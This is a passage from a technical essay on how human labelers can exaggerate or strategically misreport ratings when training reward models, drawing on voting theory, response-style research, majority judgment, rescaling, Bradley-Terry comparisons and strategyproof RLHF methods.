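These ballots did not affect who became president, and the students who rated a CD for researchers had no result to influence either. The voters' middle grades are therefore poor evidence that they would avoid the ends of the scale if the grades counted. In 2012, the researchers asked participants to treat the ballot like a real one and assumed that anyone inclined to vote strategically would do so, though they admit they can't prove it. After the 2017 experiment, Baujard and colleagues wrote that they would expect more strategic voting if a country adopted the method,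 because the media and political parties would discuss it.

A laboratory can add stakes by paying participants according to which option wins. *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting* (Igersheim, Baujard and colleagues, 2016) compared such an experiment with the 2012 ballots. The laboratory participants used the different scales in similar ways, unlike the voters at the polling stations. But the laboratory had no real politicians for people to like or dislike, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the money.

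### People who favor the ends by habit

Some people choose the end points of a scale more often than others do, whatever the question. Survey researchers call this extreme response style. They can only measure how much people differ from one another, because nobody knows how often a person without any response style would choose an end point.

To separate style from opinion, they look at one person's answers to many questions. One common model, for a question with four possible answers numbered 0 to 3, is

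$$P(k) \propto \exp(a\,k\,\theta + b\,e_k\,\eta + c_k)$$

Here $P(k)$ is the probability of answer $k$, $\theta$ is the person's opinion and $\eta$ is their style. The number $e_k$ is 1 for the two end answers and 0 for the two in the middle, while $a$, $b$ and $c_k$ describe the question. A higher $\theta$ shifts a person's answers up the scale, and a higher $\eta$ shifts them toward both ends. If $b\eta$ rises by 1, the odds of an end answer over a middle one are multiplied by 2.7, whatever the person's opinion.

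Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2026), in *How Extreme Is It Anyways?*, fitted models of this kind to questionnaires from PISA, the international assessment of 15-year-old students. They found extreme response style to be very common across countries, topics and years. The students had little to gain from their answers, so they probably didn't choose extreme ones strategically. In an earlier study they cite, not correcting for this style reduced the variance a model could explain from 69.5% to 53.5%.

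The habit also lasts. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (2016) reports that in a German panel, stable traits explained on average between 49% and 59% of the differences in response style at any one time. (The figure covers the tendency to agree with statements as well as the tendency to choose end points.)

An honest labeler who habitually uses the ends of the scale affects an average the same way an exaggerator does. Suppose two labelers prefer one answer to another equally strongly, but the first rates the answers 5 and 1 and the second rates them 4 and 2. The first labeler has twice as much influence on the gap between the answers' average scores. If one nationality or age group favors the ends of the scale, its preferences also get extra weight.

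However, the two causes should produce different patterns. A labeler who habitually uses the ends of the scale does so across topics, while one who wants to sway the result has reason to exaggerate mainly on the questions they care about. A developer who records who gave each rating can check for these patterns.

### How labelers use numerical scales

An early machine translation experiment suggests how much these habits matter. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had 16 students rate 800 German-to-English translations on a five-point scale and another 14 compare the same translations in pairs. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

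Agreement between students was low for both ratings (0.23) and comparisons (0.24). Subtracting each student's average rating and dividing by that student's standard deviation removes differences in how high or how widely people rate. This raised agreement to 0.28, so personal habits explained some of the disagreement, but most of it remained. When students saw the same items again, they were more consistent with themselves in comparisons (0.51) than in ratings (0.40), but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

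Kreutzer and colleagues also trained reward models on both kinds of judgment. For the comparisons they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a labeler prefers one of them. The models trained on standardized ratings ranked translations more accurately, as measured by how much editing each translation needed to match a human one. The ratings may have had an advantage, because 800 translations make 800 items to rate but only 400 pairs. The students also had no stake in which translation won, so the experiment compares the two formats only among people with no reason to distort their judgments.

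*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains a much larger set of ratings, all of chatbots. The 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, were paid to talk with 21 language models. They saw up to four responses to their first message and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them.

The scores spiked at 1, 50 and 100 and were spread smoothly in between. A score of 50 meant that the participant hadn't moved the slider, and a score of 1 or 100 meant that they had pushed it all the way to one end. In the first turn, most participants used a wide range of the scale, and their scores centered on the midpoint or slightly above it.

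These ratings had one consequence: the highest-rated model continued the conversation. But a participant could secure a favorite by rating it one point above the others, so exaggeration brought no benefit. In later turns, participants rated two responses from the model they had chosen, and the gaps between scores shrank because these responses were more alike. Someone trying to make one response win by as much as possible would have kept the gap wide.

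Two years later, 530 of the participants returned for *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They talked with four models at once, then rated each conversation from 0 to 100, ranked the models and stated what they would pay for each. A model fine-tuned to the participant's own earlier feedback averaged 5.8 points more than the unmodified model and 1.5 points more than a model fine-tuned on everyone's feedback together. The 1.5-point difference was too small to show up reliably in first-place rankings.

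Individual ratings were less dependable than these averages suggest. In about 31% of trials, the option a participant rated highest differed from the one they ranked first, although some of these cases may be ties. An odd rating is therefore weak evidence that a labeler is trying to sway the result.

### Who has a motive to exaggerate

Paid labelers usually gain nothing from the scores a reward model gives. They may want to finish quickly, which could explain some of the untouched sliders in PRISM. If they expect the developer to discard outliers, they also have a reason to stay close to the grades they think others will give. The evidence is best for paid labelers, and it suggests that they use middle grades freely. But they can still care about how the model behaves. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants how AI should behave, some complained about censorship and political correctness.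 A labeler who feels that way has a reason to exaggerate on political questions, even if it doesn't affect their pay.

Users have a more direct interest in the result, because they use the model. If everyone shares one chatbot, a user whose taste differs from the average has the same reason to exaggerate as the labeler who wants a particular score, although each rating has so little influence that many users won't bother. Personalization weakens this incentive. If a developer trained a separate model for each user, there would be no other users' ratings to offset, and the formula for the best report, with $n = 1$, gives $r = t$, an honest rating. The model in *PRISM-X* is only partly personalized, since users still share most of its parameters.

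The evidence on users is indirect. Hotel guests who saw the current average rating moved their public ratings toward it, whereas people who exaggerate would have moved away from it. Kreutzer and colleagues mention an earlier project in which training on 148,000 ratings, given on a five-star scale by users of an e-commerce site, had disappointing results. They suspect the judgments were unreliable and don't mention exaggeration.

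Organized groups can shift an average much more than a lone user can. If 30 of an answer's 300 raters agree to report 5 instead of 3, they raise its average by 0.2 points. They can also share what they know about other people's ratings, which helps them work out the best report. The French researchers expect parties to coach their supporters in this way, but have not observed it.

A company whose product appears in a ranking has a commercial motive to manipulate it. Fake reviews are evidence that some businesses do this, although they contribute much less to extreme ratings than self-selection does. A company that can create accounts doesn't need a scale with many grades, because a thousand false yes-or-no votes do as much damage as a thousand false ratings. Removing intensity from the format doesn't prevent this, so the developer has to verify who is voting.

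In *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark of AI peer reviewers, DeepSeek's scores clustered at 2 and 8, very unlike the human distribution, while GPT-5's scores came closest to it. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), AI scores for the political leaning of texts clustered in the middle of the scale, while scores for sentiment clustered toward the two ends. The sentiment scores were the closest to human labels, so many of those texts may really have been strongly positive or negative.

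People sometimes give more extreme ratings than AI raters do. *StereoTales* (2026) reports that humans used the top of a harmfulness scale more freely. The choice of scale can also affect how closely human and AI ratings agree. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), agreement was best on a 0–5 scale and worst on a 0–10 scale.

These patterns are evidence of habit, not of an attempt to influence the result. A model could favor its own answers over a rival's while giving only moderate scores, so testing for favoritism requires comparing its scores with those of other judges. But habit alone can distort a reward model when a single AI judge supplies all the ratings, because no other labelers dilute its effect. *PRAIB* concludes that developers would have to normalize the scores from DeepSeek and two other models before using them in place of human ratings.

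## Medians, rescaling and the limits of strategyproof rules

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when labelers disagree, training a reward model on their judgments resolves the disagreement by some rule, even if the developer never chose one. Training with squared error averages the ratings. The developer can instead apply other rules to the same ratings that give exaggeration less influence.

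### Taking the median

Suppose five labelers rate an answer 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The median, or middle rating, is 5. The labeler who gave 7 wants a higher score, but changing the 7 to a 10 leaves the median at 5. That labeler can only move the median by going below 5, which lowers it. Similarly, labelers below the median can only raise it, and the one in the middle already has the score they want. So nobody can do better than reporting their target score, as long as preferences are what economists call single-peaked, meaning that each labeler likes a result less the further it falls from their target on either side.

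Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified all the rules with this property, known as strategyproof rules, under which no participant can get a better result by misreporting. He assumed single-peaked preferences, reports that contain only the target, equal treatment of participants, and efficiency, which means that no other result would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Under these assumptions, every strategyproof rule takes the median of the participants' reports and a smaller number of fixed ballots that the designer adds in advance.

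Adding fixed ballots, which are preset ratings counted alongside the labelers' own, can make the median change less abruptly. If three labelers rate an answer 0, 0 and 10, the median is 0. If one of the first two switches to 10, the median jumps to 10. With fixed ballots at 3.3 and 6.7, the median instead moves from 3.3 to 6.7, matching the mean in both cases. A labeler who wants the result to be as close as possible to a particular score still has no reason to exaggerate.

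Taking the median with evenly spaced fixed ballots also gives the result that strategic raters reach when a developer averages their ratings. The two raters who wanted 0.4 and 0.5 ended up with a mean of 0.5 after exaggerating as far as they could. With one fixed ballot at 0.5, the median of their honest reports and that ballot is also 0.5, and the developer gets ratings that still describe what the raters think.

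The median also resists the exaggeration that changed which answer had the higher mean in the earlier example with five labelers. Suppose the three who slightly prefer answer A each grade it at 6 and B at 5, and the two who strongly prefer B grade A at 3 and B at 7. These grades match the earlier totals of 24 for A and 29 for B, and the medians are 6 for A and 5 for B. If one of the three reports 10 for A and 0 for B instead, the medians don't change.

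But the median picks A, even though A's honest grades average 4.8 and B's average 5.8. The exaggerator gets the result they wanted without exaggerating. Even if the two labelers who strongly prefer B graded A at 0 and B at 10, sincerely or not, the median would still pick A. The median resists overstated intensity because it doesn't depend on how far a grade lies from the middle, so it also discards much genuine intensity.

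### Majority judgment

*A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (Balinski and Laraki, 2007) builds a complete voting method, called majority judgment, from medians. Voters grade the options as in evaluative voting, often with words such as "Excellent" or "Mediocre", but the option with the highest median wins. If the number of voters is even, the lower of the two middle grades counts as the median. If two options have the same median, the method removes one copy of that grade from each and compares the new medians, repeating until they differ.

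Balinski and Laraki measure how exposed a rule is to manipulation by adding the number of voters who could raise an option's result to the number who could lower it. With $n$ voters, this sum can reach $2n$ for the mean, because any voter whose score isn't at an end of the scale can move the mean in either direction. For the median it never exceeds $n + 1$, so with five labelers the sum is at most 6, compared with 10 for the mean.

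They also prove that the only strategyproof rules for grading a single option are those that take the grade at a fixed rank, such as the highest, the second-highest or the median. This set of rules is smaller than Moulin's because they require the result to rise whenever every voter raises their grade, which rules out fixed ballots in the middle of the scale. *Monotonicity and Manipulability of Ordinal and Cardinal Social Choice Functions*, a dissertation, drops that requirement and finds that strategyproof rules can then handle a polarized electorate better and stay closer to the voters' grades.

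Majority judgment doesn't always follow the majority. Suppose five labelers grade two answers like this:

| Labeler | Grade for A | Grade for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 |

Three of the five prefer A, but B wins because its median grade is 7 and A's is 5. B also has the higher mean, so in this case grading helped a minority with strong preferences.

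The third labeler can undo this by reporting 10 for A instead of 5, which raises A's median to 9 and makes A win. Medians protect against exaggeration only if labelers want each answer to get a particular score, and this labeler just wants A to beat B.

Balinski and Laraki prove that no rule in their framework fully protects comparisons between options. Medians protect them partly, because a labeler who wants A to overtake B may be able to raise A's median or lower B's, but never both. A labeler can raise A's median only if their own grade for A is at or below it, and can lower B's only if their grade for B is at or above it. Since B's median is the higher of the two, anyone who could do both would have graded B above A, and so wouldn't want A to win. Under the mean, a labeler can do both, as the exaggerator in the earlier example did.

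Under majority judgment, a very small exaggeration is sometimes enough to reverse the order of two candidates. Balinski and Laraki, in *Judge*, apply the rule to the scores that nine judges gave at a 2001 figure skating championship, which used a different rule. The skaters Honda and Weiss both had a median of 10.8, and Honda placed ahead because his next grade was 10.7 and Weiss's was 10.6. The four judges who had scored Honda above 10.8 couldn't have raised his median even by acting together. But one judge had given Weiss 10.6 and Honda 10.3. If that judge had given Weiss 10.7, the two skaters would have tied on the first three comparisons, and Weiss would have won on the fourth.

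Ties would be common in reward model training. The median of three ratings on a five-point scale has only five possible values, and ratings of 1, 3 and 3 give the same median as 3, 3 and 5. When Balinski and Laraki tested their method at a wine competition, 97% of the grades fell on three of the five levels. They can turn the whole sequence of tie-breaks into one number, so that grades of 7, 7, 9, 10 and 11 become 9.07100711, but a reward model trained on such numbers would hardly register the later decimals. (For rewards learned from comparisons, researchers have proposed taking a median of models fitted to each labeler separately.)

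### Rescaling each labeler's scores

Rescaling puts every labeler's scores on a common scale while keeping information about the distances between scores, which a median ignores. One method subtracts a labeler's lowest score from each of their scores and divides by the gap between their highest and lowest, so that everyone's scores run from 0 to 1. Another method, standardization, subtracts the labeler's mean and divides by their standard deviation, as the translation researchers did with their students' ratings.

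Either method corrects for habitual differences in how people use a scale, so a labeler who rates three answers 5, 3 and 1 no longer has twice the influence of one who rates them 4, 3 and 2.

Relative utilitarianism, which Dhillon and Mertens derived from a set of axioms in 1999, adds up utilities that run from 0 to 1 for each person. In *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013) regard this total as what range voting, another name for evaluative voting, is meant to maximize, but admit that the choice of scale is "arguably ad hoc". In the theory they use, a person's utilities represent their choices between gambles, and doubling every utility or adding ten to it doesn't change those choices. The choices therefore don't determine a common scale, so a designer has to pick one to add up different people's utilities.

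With only two answers, rescaling removes intensity altogether. Grades of 6 and 5 become 1 and 0, and so do grades of 10 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect, because any two different scores become 1 and −1. The five labelers in the running example then choose A by three votes to two, as they would in a majority vote.

Suppose there is a third answer, C, which all five labelers grade at 0. The three who prefer A had grades of 6, 5 and 0 for A, B and C, which become 1, 0.83 and 0. The other two had grades of 3, 7 and 0, which become 0.43, 1 and 0. A's total is 3.86 and B's is 4.5, so B wins. Adding C restored enough intensity to change the winner. A labeler's influence on one comparison therefore depends on what else was in the batch.

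Rescaling also brings back the motive to exaggerate. If one of the three labelers lowers B from 5 to 0, the same grade as C, that labeler's rescaled grade for B falls from 0.83 to 0. B's total drops to 3.67 and A wins. Rescaling stops labelers from gaining influence by stretching the whole scale, but they can still push the middle options to either end. When the electorate is large, a labeler does best by giving every answer either the top or the bottom grade, as under ordinary evaluative voting.

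Dividing a labeler's ratings by their standard deviation makes exaggeration a tradeoff but doesn't remove the motive for it. Suppose a labeler honestly grades four answers 8, 6, 4 and 2, but cares mainly about the second beating the third. After rescaling, the gap between those two is 0.89. The labeler can widen it to 2 by reporting 10, 10, 0 and 0, but gives up any influence over whether the first answer beats the second or the third beats the fourth. The fixed variance acts as a budget for the spread of the ratings, and a labeler who cares about one comparison more than the others will use more of the budget on it.

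Rescaling can also make a weak preference count as a strong one. A labeler who finds every answer about equally good, and grades them all between 5 and 5.2, gets as much influence as one who finds one answer excellent and another dangerous.

### Why strategyproof rules can use so little

Medians and rescaling each leave some labelers with a reason to misreport. A rule that picks a winner without using chance can remove that reason for every labeler only if it ignores intensity. Suppose a labeler could change the winner from A to B by reporting different strengths of preference in the same order. They would then always report the strengths that produce the answer they prefer, whatever their real ones are. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016), a working paper whose final version appeared in 2020, starts from this argument.

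The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, goes further and shows that such rules can hardly use the order either. It makes these assumptions:

- At least three options can win.
- Participants may rank the options in any order.
- The rule doesn't use chance.

Under these assumptions, only a dictatorship is strategyproof, meaning that one fixed participant's favorite always wins. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen note that this holds for ballots with scores as well as for rankings, so neither a mean nor a median is strategyproof here. With only two answers, the theorem doesn't apply, and a majority vote is strategyproof.

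More rules are strategyproof if they can use chance. Gibbard showed in 1977 that when participants want to maximize their expected utility, every strategyproof rule based on rankings is a lottery over two simpler kinds of rule. One kind consults a single participant, for example by picking one of their top two options at random. The other chooses between two options fixed in advance. Choosing two answers at random and holding a majority vote between them is therefore strategyproof, but it may pick a winner that everyone dislikes. The only strategyproof rule that always elects an option when all participants rank it first is random dictatorship, in which a lottery decides whose favorite wins. Hylland proved in 1980 that this is still true when participants report utilities instead of rankings.

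Without that requirement, a strategyproof rule can use intensity. Ehlers and colleagues give an example with one participant and three options. Set the value of the best option to 1 and the worst to 0, and let $\theta$ be the value of the middle one. The rule picks the best, middle and worst options with probabilities

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\theta^2}{4}, \qquad \frac{\theta}{2}, \qquad \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\theta}{2} + \frac{\theta^2}{4}$$

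Someone whose true value is $\theta$ but who reports $\theta'$ loses $(\theta - \theta')^2/4$ in expected utility, so an honest report always maximizes expected utility. The voter from the first section valued three options at 10, 6 and 0, so their $\theta$ is 0.6. An honest report gives the options probabilities of 41%, 30% and 29%, for an expected utility of 0.59. Reporting a middle value of 1 changes the probabilities to 25%, 50% and 25% and lowers expected utility to 0.55, while reporting 0 lowers it to 0.5. A developer could extend the rule to a group by applying it to the scores of one labeler drawn at random.

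The rule keeps labelers honest, but as a result it picks the labeler's least favorite answer 29% of the time, even if everyone agrees which answer is worst.

### When intensity has to be ignored

Ehlers and colleagues ask how much intensity any strategyproof rule can use. Their main result covers rules that use chance, and participants who maximize expected utility. Such a rule must almost always give the same result for two reports if one is a shifted or stretched copy of the other. It must always do so if small changes in a report always produce small changes in the probabilities. A strategyproof rule therefore has rescaling built in, and can respond only to where the middle options lie between the best and the worst.

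They then prove that any uniformly continuous strategyproof rule must ignore intensity completely. Under a uniformly continuous rule, reports within some fixed distance of each other lead to similar probabilities, wherever they lie on the scale. The lottery above is not uniformly continuous. Utilities of 0.010, 0.009 and 0 are very close to utilities of 0.010, 0.001 and 0, but the lottery gives the middle option a 45% chance in the first case and 5% in the second.

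Heo and Manjunath (2025), in *Ordinality in Random Allocation*, consider uniform continuity a strong assumption because shrinking everyone's utilities toward zero can bring any two reports with the same order arbitrarily close together. They assume only ordinary continuity, on utilities with a fixed total, and still find that the rule must ignore intensity. But their proof also requires that the rule be efficient and that nobody can change what others receive without changing their own allocation. It covers only three people sharing three objects by lottery, and whether it extends to larger groups is an open question.

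Ehlers and colleagues show that with only two options, a strategyproof rule must ignore intensity, even if it uses chance. This result requires no continuity assumption and is probably the most important one for reward models. A labeler who prefers A, whether mildly or intensely, wants the highest available probability of A and will report whatever strength produces it. A developer who shows labelers two responses at a time therefore can't reward honest reports of intensity if those reports affect only which response wins.

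Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen measure how much total utility a strategyproof rule can lose. They scale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, then compare the total the rule delivers in the worst case with the best possible total. No strategyproof rule, even one that uses intensity, can guarantee 94% of the best total for every number of options.

With three options and many voters, electing a random voter's favorite guarantees about half of the best total. For the best strategyproof rule that uses only rankings, the guarantee lies between 61.6% and 64.1%. A rule that also uses intensity, through a lottery much like the one above, guarantees more than 66%. So intensity helps a strategyproof rule, but only by a few percentage points in this comparison.

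The guarantees get much worse as options are added. With $m$ options, one strategyproof rule picks an option at random with probability 3/4, and otherwise picks at random from the top $\sqrt{m}$ options of a randomly chosen voter. It guarantees at least $0.37\,m^{-3/4}$ of the best total. For large electorates, no strategyproof rule based on rankings can guarantee a share larger than a constant multiple of $m^{-2/3}$. These are worst cases, and ordinary disagreements between labelers may do far less damage.

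### What restricted preferences and payments change

The theorems are weaker when some preferences can't occur. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to Moulin's medians because single-peaked preferences rule out most of the possible orders. For example, no one can prefer both 3 and 7 to 5. But restricting the orders doesn't let a strategyproof rule use intensity. The results of Ehlers and colleagues hold for any set of permitted orders, provided that participants can hold those preferences with any strength.

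Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use a different restriction. They assume that each person values an answer as a weighted sum of its features, and that people differ only in the weights. This allows strategyproof rules other than random dictatorship. For example, a developer can settle each choice between two answers by a separate vote that counts which answer each person prefers and ignores how strongly they prefer it.

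Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can still deliver an arbitrarily small share of the best possible total when a few people care intensely about something and most others mildly prefer the opposite. In their data on kidney allocation, food donation, chatbot responses and trolley problems, the loss was limited because this pattern didn't arise. No one has yet fully described the strategyproof rules for people who maximize expected utility.

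A designer can also require only that telling the truth be best on average, given what a participant believes about the others, rather than in every case. Ehlers and colleagues show that simply adding up utilities fails even this weaker test under mild conditions. But Kim constructs a rule for cases where the options look alike in advance that passes the test, uses intensity and achieves a higher total utility than any rule based on rankings.

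If participants value the options in money, and their utility is that value minus what they pay, a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism can pick the option with the highest total value and still be strategyproof. It charges each participant for the loss that their report causes to everyone else.

Suppose the grades in the running example were dollar values. Three labelers value A over B by $1 each, and two value B over A by $4 each, so B wins $8 to $3 and nobody pays. If one of the three who prefer A claims a difference of $10, A wins $12 to $8. Without that labeler, B would have won $8 to $2, so the others are $6 worse off in total. The exaggerator has to pay that $6 for a result worth $1 to them.

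An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe a more general condition, due to Rochet. When participants can pay, a rule can be made strategyproof exactly when it is cyclically monotone. This means that, with everyone else's reports fixed, shifting outcomes along any list of one participant's possible valuations never raises the total value. In such a shift, each valuation gets the outcome that the rule chose for the next one on the list, and the last gets the first's. Many rules that use intensity meet this condition, including the one that maximizes total value. But dollar amounts measure how much an answer matters to a labeler only if a dollar is worth about the same to every labeler.

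## Pairwise comparisons and the influence of one labeler

A developer who worries about exaggerated scores can instead collect pairwise comparisons, in which a labeler reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. The developer stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one, but not how close the decision was. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard way to train a reward model on these records is to fit the Bradley-Terry model to them.

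### What one comparison can change

Let $g$ be the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a labeler makes this choice is

$$\sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

Training minimizes $-\ln \sigma(g)$, whose derivative with respect to $g$ is $-(1 - \sigma(g))$. Each comparison therefore pushes the two scores apart with a strength of $1 - \sigma(g)$, which is the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice. This strength is always between 0 and 1. It depends on how far the model already scores one response, A, above the other, B:

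| A's lead over B | Push from "A is better" | Push from "B is better" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A comparison label pushes the model's scores a little if it agrees with them and more if it contradicts them, but the push never exceeds 1. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) shows that swapping the chosen and rejected responses reverses the push and multiplies its size by exactly $e^{g}$, where $g$ is the chosen response's lead in score before the swap. For a lead of 3, the factor is about 20. Under squared error, the push keeps growing as a rating moves away from the model's score, so labelers gain influence by giving extreme ratings.

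A labeler can't overstate "A is better" in a single answer. In the running example, three labelers slightly prefer A and two strongly prefer B. If each compares the two once, the vote is three to two, and the best-fitting gap is $\ln(3/2)$, or about 0.41 in A's favor. The labeler who reported 10 and 0 instead of 6 and 5 can't exaggerate that way here, and neither can the two who strongly prefer B. But A wins even though B had the higher honest ratings, which is the same result that ratings give when everyone exaggerates.

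Comparisons also remove some of the differences in how people use a scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that only the gap between two scores affects the model's predictions, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. A generous labeler and a harsh one give the same label when they agree on which response is better.

The cap applies to the push on the scores, not to its effect on the finished model. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculate how a reward model's weights shift when the developer counts one labeler's answers to one question slightly more heavily. For a model whose scores are weighted sums of a response's features, the shift is proportional to

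$$(\sigma(g_n) - \sigma(g))\,H^{-1}\alpha$$

Here $g_n$ is the gap that describes the labeler's own choices, $g$ is the model's gap, $\alpha$ is the difference between the two responses' features, and $H$ measures how strongly the other comparisons constrain the weights. The term in parentheses stays between $-1$ and $1$, but $H^{-1}$ is unbounded. If only one labeler judges legal answers, each of that labeler's choices can change the model a lot on legal questions.

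### When consistency counts as intensity

Although a single comparison records no intensity, a series of comparisons does. If a labeler picks A over B with probability $p$, the gap that fits is

$$g = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If someone would choose A 60% of the time, the gap is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. At 90% the gap is 2.2, and at 99% it is 4.6. Treating more consistent choices as stronger preferences makes sense if people waver more when they care less. But a labeler who leans only 60–40 toward A can report a strong preference by choosing A every time, and no single answer looks suspicious.

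If the labeler always chooses A, no finite score gap fits best, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) gives the simplest case, a dataset with one comparison, where minimizing the loss means widening the gap. The same happens whenever the comparisons put all the options in a perfect order, a result that *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) traces to Ford in 1957. That paper keeps the scores finite by adding a penalty on their squares.

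At the paper's penalty strength, a labeler who chooses A once produces a gap of about 0.7. Ten choices of A in a row produce a gap of 2.1, and a hundred produce 3.9. A labeler who chooses A six times out of ten produces a gap of only 0.34. The penalty limits the gap, but after ten answers the consistent labeler still has about six times the effect of the wavering one.

Large reward models have a similar problem. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a common failure in which the predicted probabilities drift toward 1, and proposes adding a term to the training objective to keep the gap finite.

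Labelers rarely see the same pair twice, but they can still exaggerate a preference by repeating it across different pairs, because a reward model scores all answers with the same parameters. Someone who slightly prefers short responses can pick the shorter one in each of 500 pairs, and the data will then look like those of a person who cares about little else.

Honest labelers can create the same impression by accident. Someone who notices every typo may always pick the response without one, even if typos hardly matter to them. Consistency therefore reflects both how easily a labeler can tell two responses apart and how much they care about the difference.

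One labeler's vote also moves the fitted scores more when the result is lopsided. Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and A wins 60–40. If one of A's supporters switches to B, the gap between their fitted scores shrinks by 0.04. If A had won 99–1, the same switch would shrink the gap by 0.7, about 17 times as much. A still wins in both cases, but the size of the gap matters once a developer averages the scores or trains a language model on them.

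*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that one kind of answer can win most comparisons against another and still have a lower average score. Suppose nine of ten answers that agree with a user score 1, the tenth scores −12, and all the answers that disagree score 0. A labeler comparing a random answer of each kind picks the agreeing one about 66% of the time. But the agreeing answers average −0.3, which is below 0 because the tenth answer almost always loses and only a very low score can account for that.

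How much influence a labeler gains by choosing more consistently depends on how the developer combines the labelers' choices. Suppose ten labelers would each choose A 60% of the time, and one of them starts choosing it 99% of the time. If the developer pools all the answers, A's share rises to 63.9% and the fitted gap rises from 0.41 to 0.57. The share can't exceed 64%, even if that labeler always chooses A. If the developer fits a gap to each labeler and averages the ten, the average rises from 0.41 to 0.82. It reaches 1.06 if the labeler chooses A 999 times in 1,000, and it has no upper limit.

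### Fitting each labeler's preferences separately

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies the second approach. Each of $k$ labelers compares pairs of responses, and an algorithm estimates how much weight each labeler gives to each feature of a response. It then chooses the behavior with the highest total value across labelers. Labelers care about how the final system behaves, and they can answer as if their weights were different from their real ones.

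In their central example, a labeler can gain by overstating the importance of a feature that nobody cares about. The following version has five labelers and three features: accuracy, mentions of a certain product, and headings.

| | Accuracy | Product mentions | Headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 1 | 9.95 |

Four labelers care only about accuracy and give it a weight of 0.25 each. The fifth cares only about product mentions and gives them a weight of 1. A is worth 9.90 in total and B is worth 1, so A wins if everyone is honest. If the fifth labeler instead pretends to care only about headings, with a weight of 1, B's apparent total rises to 9.95 and B wins. The winner's true total falls from 9.90 to 1, and shrinking the product mention can bring it as close to zero as one likes.

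The algorithm in this example limits the overall strength of each labeler's weights, but the limit doesn't help because the fifth labeler moves weight from one feature to another without adding any. To carry out the plan with comparisons, that labeler would consistently pick the response with more headings. The labeler does prefer B to A, so that answer would be honest, but on most other pairs the labeler would be reporting a false preference.

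Kleine Buening and colleagues show that labelers can also manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, a method that tries to do as well as possible for the worst-off labeler. A labeler can gain by pretending to dislike a feature they are indifferent to, because this makes them look badly off under the answer everyone else would accept.

These examples assume that the developer has enough comparisons to estimate every labeler's weights perfectly. The manipulator must also know roughly what the other labelers want and which answers are in contention. A typical paid labeler knows neither, so the examples show how bad the outcome can get but don't indicate how often it happens.

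Requiring the algorithm to be strategyproof can reduce the labelers' average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that when the best available answer is worth about 1 to each of $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method loses at least $(k-1)/k$ of the achievable average utility in the worst case. With five labelers, that is a loss of at least 80%.

The proof turns the problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to lotteries. Suppose each of five labelers has a different favorite worth 1 to them, all five share a second choice worth 0.99, and everything else is worth almost nothing. The shared second choice has a total value of 4.95, and each favorite totals about 1. A rule that follows one labeler, even one drawn at random, gets about 1. A rule that fixes two candidates in advance will probably miss the shared second choice if there are many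 candidates.

### A median of fitted preferences

To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and propose a method they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's choices most probable.) The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from their comparisons.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
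3. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers, considering every combination of weights within the margins.
4. Choose the behavior whose worst-case value under those medians is highest.

The main assumption is that the system can raise or lower each feature independently of the others, meaning that the average feature values it can reach form a box. The best behavior then maximizes every feature with a positive median and minimizes the rest, so it depends only on the sign of each median.

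If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would be the best strategy. A labeler who wants more headings already supports a positive median by reporting any positive weight, and reporting 100 instead of 1 doesn't change the median's sign. Reporting a negative weight can only hurt them. The labeler who pretended to love headings would gain nothing by pretending here, because more headings would no longer come with more product mentions.

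In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights from $n$ comparisons per labeler, and an estimate may have the wrong sign. The most that labeler $i$ can gain by misreporting is then, with high probability, about

$$\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

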